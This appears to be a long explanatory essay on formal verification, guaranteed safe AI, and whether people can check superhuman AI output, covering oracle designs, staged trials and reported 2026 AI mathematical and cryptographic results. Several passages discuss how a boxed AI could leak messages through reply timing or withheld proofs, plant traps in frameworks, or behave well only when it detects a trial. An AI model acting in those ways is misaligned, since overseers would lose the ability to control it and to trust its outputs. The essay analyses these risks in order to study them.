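In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that people can prove things about systems of symbols but not about the physical world. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. He cites the landing of the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used formal methods to check the onboard software. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of that risk.

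Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent their time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be true without being exact. The model of the heated room, for example, sets only an upper limit on oxygen use. Supporters want models that allow everything that could happen, even if the models also allow much that could not. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down for others to criticize.

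This is a good answer to the demand for exactness, but cautious models make safety harder to prove. If the model of the heated room allowed for a blocked vent, it would be true, but nobody could use it to prove that the heater was safe. Engineers need limits wide enough to hold in practice and narrow enough to prove something, and for many of the dangers people worry about, nobody knows whether such limits exist.

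Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubt that anyone could prove a piece of DNA harmless. Dickson thinks predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Defenders of the method propose asking an easier question, whether any of the virus's proteins could let it into a human cell. They would examine every pair of a viral protein and a protein on the surface of human cells. They accept that this approach would also block some useful gene therapies and is still too hard today.

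Even for the easier question, pairwise checks can miss effects that depend on several components acting together. Herpes simplex virus, for example, uses several proteins together to enter cells, so a check of one viral protein at a time could miss it. DNA can also do harm without entering human cells as a virus, for example by encoding a toxin. A machine that refuses to make any sequence on a fixed list of pathogens is a much more realistic goal, though its specification is narrower.

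Dickson also notes that, in practice, someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesizer cannot easily tell whether the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden additions. The proposed remedy is to link each proof to its machine cryptographically and build tamper-resistant hardware. That helps, but people would still have to inspect how the hardware was made, so the proof would be harder to check than one in mathematics.

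### Objections about AI

Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model has billions of parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and that verification tools can't handle models anywhere near that size. In 2017 researchers proved safety properties of 45 neural networks for a version of ACAS X for drones, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons. Dalrymple's design mostly avoids this obstacle because the verifier examines what the AI proposes, not the network itself.

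Tegmark's idea of turning a network's knowledge into code also avoids it, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning at the tasks it does best. He adds that people can easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out each answer. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to express a larger share of what they know as code. Rapid progress in verified programming makes this more plausible, but those programs solve problems that already had precise specifications, and a network's skill at recognizing a face or calming an angry customer may not have one.

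Another dispute is about when AI will be able to help. In 2024 Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought it would not help much with models and specifications until it was already too dangerous. AI has since improved very quickly at proofs, but its progress with specifications is harder to judge. The best model in the VeriContest test wrote correct specifications little more than half the time, and for xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich remained heavily involved in designing the specifications. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI expect AI assistants to suggest parts of a world model and look for surprising consequences, and people to audit the result. They don't want AI to write the whole model, because an unreliable AI could then introduce the errors that the verifier is supposed to prevent.

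### Agarwal's impossibility argument

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no method can certify that AI systems in general behave as intended on every possible input. Such a method would have to be sound (it never approves a bad system), complete (it never rejects a good one), and fast enough to use. She argues that a method can have any two of these properties but not all three.

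Part of Agarwal's case rests on known theorems. The time needed to verify a neural network can grow explosively with its size, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. For systems that can run any program, no verification method gives the right answer every time. She notes that the second result doesn't strictly apply to today's language models, because their memory is finite.

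She also argues that a finite number of observations can't establish how a system behaves on infinitely many inputs. Her example is a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The system counts as good if the threshold is at most 0.05. A good system with a threshold of 0.04 and a bad one with a threshold of 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no input in that range can't tell them apart. However many inputs the tester tries, there will be a good system and a bad one whose thresholds are too close together for those inputs to distinguish.

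This argument is strong against relying on tests but weaker against proofs, because a verifier can read the code. Anyone who sees that the threshold is 0.04 knows that the system is good without testing it. The Lean proof about even numbers likewise covered infinitely many cases in a few lines.

Supporters of provable safety had already answered the argument from known theorems. They don't need a method that works for every system, because they can design systems to be verifiable and reject any that lack a proof. This approach is incomplete, since it rejects some good systems, but Agarwal agrees that it is possible. In her experiment, a fast and sound method certified a small network on portions of up to 49% of the inputs she cared about. It gave no verdict on portions of 64% or more, but it never gave a false approval.

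Agarwal's result therefore rules out a universal certificate but not a verifier that blocks whatever it can't approve. She also writes that it is harder to make sure the certified inputs include those the system will encounter in use than to do the verification itself. Dickson describes the same gap between model and world.

### Where the models are good enough

The two sides agree more about particular uses than about the method in general. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the method for fields with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and advises against it for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. Dickson expects verified code to become important for power plants and water treatment, but doubts that guarantees will extend much beyond the code.

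| System | What the model has to describe | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File compressor | The programming language | Faults in the runtime or the hardware |
| Two aircraft | Their motion and the pilots' reactions | A pilot does the opposite of what the model assumes |
| Electrical grid | Circuits, demand and limits of the equipment | Damage or attacks beyond the assumed range |
| DNA synthesizer with a list of banned sequences | The machine and the list | Someone orders a harmful sequence that is not on the list |
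| Chatbot that must never mislead | What its readers believe and will do with each answer | Nearly anything, since no adequate model exists |

Even for software, what engineers can prove depends on whose safety the specification protects. They can prove that a program keeps its own data intact whatever anyone sends to it, because they have access to the whole program. To prove that the program will never damage another computer on the internet, they would also need a model of that computer, including any bugs its owners have not found yet, because an ordinary message might trigger one.

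Many plans contain some parts that suit the method and others that don't. A city could prove that a new bus timetable never gives a driver too long a shift or sends two buses to the same bay at once, as long as delays stay below a stated limit. But it could prove hardly anything about whether the shops will survive on a street that loses its stop, because that depends on what thousands of people decide. A model that allowed for everything they might decide would allow almost any outcome.

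## The dispute over where superhuman results can be used safely

Developers could avoid having to model the world by using a superhuman AI only for proofs and keeping its other output away from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky explores this idea in a dialogue between Alice, who proposes increasingly tight restrictions on an AI, and Bob, who looks for ways around them.

### An oracle that releases one bit

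Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that its answers could manipulate the people who read them. She limits the answers to a few bits, each a single yes or no. He points out that the AI could also send information through how long it takes to reply, so she fixes the reply time. She would then ask which of two policies is better for the world, but a hostile AI could use even that answer to steer events toward its own goals.

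Alice's final design is the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI writes a proof of it from the axioms. A checker reads the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the checker, and nobody sees the proof. Bob agrees that this might work.

An AI has very little freedom if people see only a 1 when a checker accepts its proof and a 0 otherwise. If the axioms are true and the checker has no bugs, the AI can't get a 1 for a false statement, though it can withhold the proof of a true one. A hostile AI could use that choice to send a message. Over 1,000 provable theorems, the ones and zeros could spell out 125 letters at eight bits each, so people would also have to limit how many theorems they ask about.

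Bob complains that the oracle is now useless. When Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, he asks how that would save the world. He expects such an oracle to advance some fields of mathematics by decades but AI safety research by only a week or a month, because safety researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need, and most of their work is thinking up the theorems.

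Alice then proposes that the AI suggest theorems too, for example about a framework for building AI. Bob thinks this brings the danger back, because people would build on the framework, and the AI could hide a trap in it even if every theorem about it were true.

### What the theorems of 2026 changed

AI has since proved Bob's example. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function. Claude failed, but according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), it improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis.

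On November 20 Levent Alpöge released the Lean proof he had found with Claude. By his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with a simpler setting and steered the search towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The day after the release, the Mathlib Initiative and the organization that develops Lean endorsed the proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had run it through several proof checkers.

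The proof is 17 million lines long, and no readable version exists. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can study the code, but for now most of them know hardly more than they would have learned from the oracle's single bit. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that experts still had to confirm that the Lean theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. The oracle's users would also need to check that the formal statement matched the problem they wanted solved, preferably before the AI started work.

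Mathematicians can conclude a lot from that one bit. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by less than √*x* × ln(*x*)/(8π) for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million, compared with about 37.6 billion primes. Mathematicians had also proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and these now hold without the condition.

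One bit, for true or false, would also have conveyed much of the value of the Unique Games Conjecture. Suppose someone wants to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s guarantees almost 88% of the best possible number. Researchers later proved that if the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee more, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. OpenAI's proof of the conjecture removes the first condition.

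In other cases, a yes-or-no answer would have left out most of what mathematicians wanted. For example, it would have told them that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds, but not how. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls OpenAI's result only the second solution to a Millennium Prize problem. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result, which needs no outside force. Engineers can keep using the equations, because real fluids consist of molecules and the equations only approximate them.

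A research version of Claude also proved in November that VP and VNP differ, as Eisele (2026) mentions in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* The proof concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a table of numbers much like the better-known determinant. A computer can find the determinant with relatively few additions and multiplications, but the number of these steps needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The proof does not settle the related question of whether P equals NP.

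None of these theorems shows how to build an AI that people can trust, so Bob's prediction about safety research has held up. The proofs matter for safety mainly as evidence of what AI can do. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis only about three months before it was proved, and Williams asks in an article whether the result is an early warning of dangerously advanced AI.

But Bob overlooks theorems about things people have already built. If engineers have written a program and a specification, then "this program meets this specification" is a theorem fixed in advance, and they need only one bit. Such theorems have already made the operating system seL4 harder to attack, and they could make it harder for an AI to break into other computers. But they wouldn't be useful in the sense Bob has in mind, which is preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI.

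### True results that can do harm

A correct result can do damage when someone uses it. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Anyone can check with a single multiplication that 3,233 is 53 × 61, and a computer can check the factors of a 600-digit number almost instantly. A computer could therefore confirm every answer from a new factoring program, but the more often the program was right about numbers that large, the more dangerous it would be, because people could use it to break RSA.

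In September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs). Factoring RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that this was the second record in 16 days, but that the 2,048-bit RSA-2048 remains out of reach for conventional computers.

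Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November the agents, working with cryptographers, found easier ways to forge signatures and factor keys for older 1,024-bit RSA, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Breaking a 1,024-bit key is usually estimated to take about 2⁸⁰ operations, and breaking a 2,048-bit key about 2¹¹², or about four billion times as many. An improvement that endangers old keys may therefore make no practical difference to newer ones.

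Whether such a discovery helps or harms can depend on when it comes. In July, Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. Birch (2026) writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry. In the smallest test version, the symmetry reduced the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the method from the US standards process.

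Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither this attack nor a second one, on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, affects systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is just now choosing replacements for RSA. He adds that this would not hold if AI undermined all the candidates.

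If HAWK had already been protecting software updates around the world, the same discovery could have let attackers forge them. For encrypted messages, even a quick switch to a new key protects only future messages, not copies that someone has already stored. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. US organizations have until 2030 to replace the encryption of their most important systems, and until 2031 for digital signatures.

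Even experts can struggle to predict what a correct result will lead to. In November Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that attacks certain problems about structured lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions on which the new US encryption standards rely. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than they had expected. If *n* measures the size of each component of the lattice and the number of components stays the same, the computation grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*) instead of exponentially. When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², but *n*^(log₂ *n*) rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

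These figures leave out enormous constants. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, vastly more than older attacks. The standards also increase security by adding components while keeping *n* at 256, so the formula for growing *n* doesn't directly apply. The cryptographers expect the attack to improve but can't say whether it will ever become practical.

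They also mention recent attacks on structured lattices that need only conventional computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles. Someone checking the refutation would not have needed to think about encryption.

So far the practical damage seems small. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Experts in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly to new methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google support the upgrade, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

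Developers can also have a dangerous result checked without publishing it. Anthropic showed its lattice results to cryptographers and the US government first. In March 2026 Google went further by withholding the design of a quantum attack on elliptic-curve encryption, which protects most blockchains. *Google Builds a Quantum Attack on Crypto Encryption, But Won't Publish It* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the attack needs only a twentieth of the resources in earlier estimates. Instead of the design, Google published a zero-knowledge proof, which can convince others that a claim is true without revealing the details behind it.

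Google's approach comes close to Alice's oracle and gives her single bit a practical use. It isn't harmless, though, because other researchers now know that a better attack exists and is worth looking for.

### Whether people can check a decisive plan

Yudkowsky doubts that a safe but limited AI can solve the main problem. In his 2022 list of dangers, on MIRI's website, he argues that someone else would later build a more powerful and dangerous one. An AI would have to do something to prevent this, which he calls a "pivotal" act. He illustrates how much power he thinks this takes with the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, though he doesn't recommend doing so.

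He then argues that people couldn't check such a plan before using it. If they already knew how to do the job, they wouldn't need the AI. So the AI must know something about the world that they don't, at least that a certain sequence of actions works. Without that knowledge, they can't work out everything the actions will lead to, and an AI that wants to deceive them can choose a plan with consequences they won't foresee.

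The weakness in this argument is that people may be able to check work they can't do themselves. They may lack the time to do it rather than the knowledge. Mathematicians understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem long before Claude wrote it out in Lean in 11 days. People can also learn new facts from an AI and test them separately. The metalworker with the drawing of an air conditioner, for example, could first compress some gas and feel it get hot. People also don't need to predict everything a plan will do if they can rule out serious harm. Yudkowsky could answer that a plan this powerful may do a kind of harm that nobody thought to rule out.

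Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, including that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from people. But he calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in virtually every field of research and development, verifying a result is much easier than producing it.

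Christiano also argues that safety does not require a single decisive act, because AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research or showing convincingly that unsafe systems are a threat. He expects early powerful systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine the abilities they learn in large projects, with many people involved at first.

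Experience with research supports him up to a point. When two AI agents spent six days on unpublished research questions, human experts recognized fundamental flaws that the agents had failed to fix. But checking a research result usually takes experiments, other people's attempts to build on it, and sometimes years of use, as well as reading it. Cardiologists could have explained the plan behind CAST in two sentences, but they needed the trial to discover that the treatment was killing patients.

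HAWK is evidence for both sides. Experts missed its weakness for two years, so checking was harder than it looked. But AI then did the checking in 60 hours, and people who review an AI's plans may have similar help, if they can trust it.

Most scientists and engineers want their work to succeed, which makes it easier to check. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the flaws that arise by accident. Someone who knows their methods and wants to plant a flaw will choose one of the other 10%, and the reviewers may catch nothing. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to recognize laboratory emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. The cars passed for years until researchers measured their exhaust on the road.

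### Halting programs and faulty products

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, thinks the belief that checking is easier rests partly on a misunderstanding of computer science. Many puzzles, such as sudokus, have solutions that are easier to check than to find. These puzzles belong to a class called NP, which by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they are not evidence that checking is easier for problems outside that class.

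Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually halts. Anyone can do this, for instance with a program that prints 1 and stops. But checking such programs is the halting problem, which no method can solve in all cases. Even a few lines of Python can be very hard to judge:

```python
n = 1
while divisor_sum(n) <= bound(n):
    n = n + 1
```

Here `divisor_sum(n)` adds up all the numbers that divide *n*, and `bound(n)` is *H* + *e*^*H* × ln *H*, where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the bound is about 28.3, so the program goes on to 13. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the sum never exceeds the bound if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. On a computer with perfect precision and unlimited memory, this program would run forever, but nobody could be sure of that until November 2026.

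The example refutes the claim that checking is always easier, but it assumes that the checker must judge every program anyone might submit. A checker can instead accept only programs that have either a proof that they halt or a built-in limit, such as a counter that stops them after a million steps. Guaranteed safe AI similarly blocks actions that lack a proof of safety. But for most plans in an open world, nobody can supply a proof, so people who insisted on one would have to refuse nearly everything.

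Wentworth also points to ordinary products whose faults buyers overlook, such as the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It gets rid of heat by blowing room air out through the hose, and warm outside air flows in through gaps to replace it. Suppose a unit removes 3 kilowatts of heat and blows out 300 cubic metres of air an hour. If it is 10°C hotter outside than inside, the incoming air brings back about 1 kilowatt, a third of the cooling. Buyers who feel the cold air in front of the machine may still be satisfied.

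An engineer could calculate this loss in minutes, so checking the air conditioner is still much easier than designing it. But most buyers lack the training to check it or don't bother. The manufacturer can therefore sell more by improving what buyers notice and neglecting what they don't, even without intending to deceive them. Developers who train an AI on the approval of hurried reviewers create a similar incentive.

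The arguments concern very different situations:

| Situation | What people check | Might the producer deceive them? | Can they undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, in Christiano's argument | Results, often through experiments and years of use | Rarely | Usually |
| Wentworth's programs | Whether any given program halts | It makes no difference, as no general method exists | Usually, by stopping the program |
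| Wentworth's products | What they notice when they buy or use them | Sometimes | Usually, by returning the product |
| Yudkowsky's pivotal plan | Every serious consequence, before use | Possibly | Perhaps never |

Christiano may therefore be right about most research, and Yudkowsky may be right about a decisive plan. They still disagree about whether many results that people can test and correct are enough to make the world safe, or whether it also needs at least one plan that has to work the first time.

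*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A likely reason is that developers can use a mechanical check as a reward in training, as they do with Lean proofs. If the gap lasts, people will have superhuman proofs well before they have superhuman plans. The delay may not protect them, because an AI can produce plans they can't assess even if it is worse at planning than at proving theorems. People impressed by its proofs may also trust its plans more than they should.

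### When staged trials can replace a proof

People usually try something new on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong, rather than asking for a proof first. Suppose a plan would harm one household in 100, and a city tries it on 100 households, then on 1,000, then on a million. There is a 63% chance that at least one household in the first group is harmed. If none is, the problem will almost certainly show up in the second group, where the plan would harm about ten households. If the city started with a million households, the plan would harm about 10,000.

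Harmless trials can show that a risk is probably low, but not that it is zero. If *n* independent trials all go well, the risk per trial is probably below 3/*n*, since at a risk of 3/*n* the chance of seeing no harm would be only about 5%. So 300 harmless trials make a risk above 1% unlikely. Ruling out a risk above one in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 harmless trials.

The harm also has to appear in a small trial, and soon enough for people to act on it. A trial of refrigerators in a thousand homes would not have revealed that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, because the damage came from decades of use around the world. People must also be able to reverse the change. If a city removes a bus stop and restores it after a month, most shops on the street will recover, but if it waits two years, some will have closed for good. Nobody can withdraw a method of breaking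 encryption once it is public, so developers can only stage its disclosure, as Anthropic did with its lattice results.

An AI that can tell a trial from real use may defeat the method. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has an ordinary fault that shows up in one trial in 100. After 1,000 trials without a problem, that chance falls to about one in 200,000. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the system is hostile and behaves well whenever it is on trial. A safe system and a hostile one would both pass all 1,000 trials, so the chance that it is hostile is still 10%. More trials would help only if the AI mistook some of them for real use.

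Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having only one chance. He writes that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which safety methods work. But they couldn't learn from a mistake that killed everyone, and they can't safely train an AI by letting it attempt things that could do so and correcting it afterwards. He also expects some problems to first appear when an AI could overpower people, so tests on weaker systems would miss them.

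Christiano agrees that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. For example, researchers can create small-scale examples of an AI that deceives its developers and study them. He also sees no need for a sudden leap from weak systems to powerful ones, since developers can keep training and testing as capabilities gradually increase. He worries more that companies will be able to sell useful products without solving the problem, so nothing will force them to learn from their experiments in time.

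Gradual progress helps only if each system resembles the one people have already tested. Claude's failure at the Riemann hypothesis in August was a poor predictor of what Alpöge would achieve with Claude by November, though his guidance may explain part of the difference. If capabilities change that much within months, the results of a year-long trial will always apply to a system that is no longer in use.

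A series of stages can also be irreversible even if each stage is easy to undo. A city could let an AI run its traffic lights, then its buses, and then its power grid, and be able to undo each change within a day. But ten years later, the people who knew how to run these systems might have retired. To find out whether it could still go back, the city would have to run the systems without the AI from time to time.
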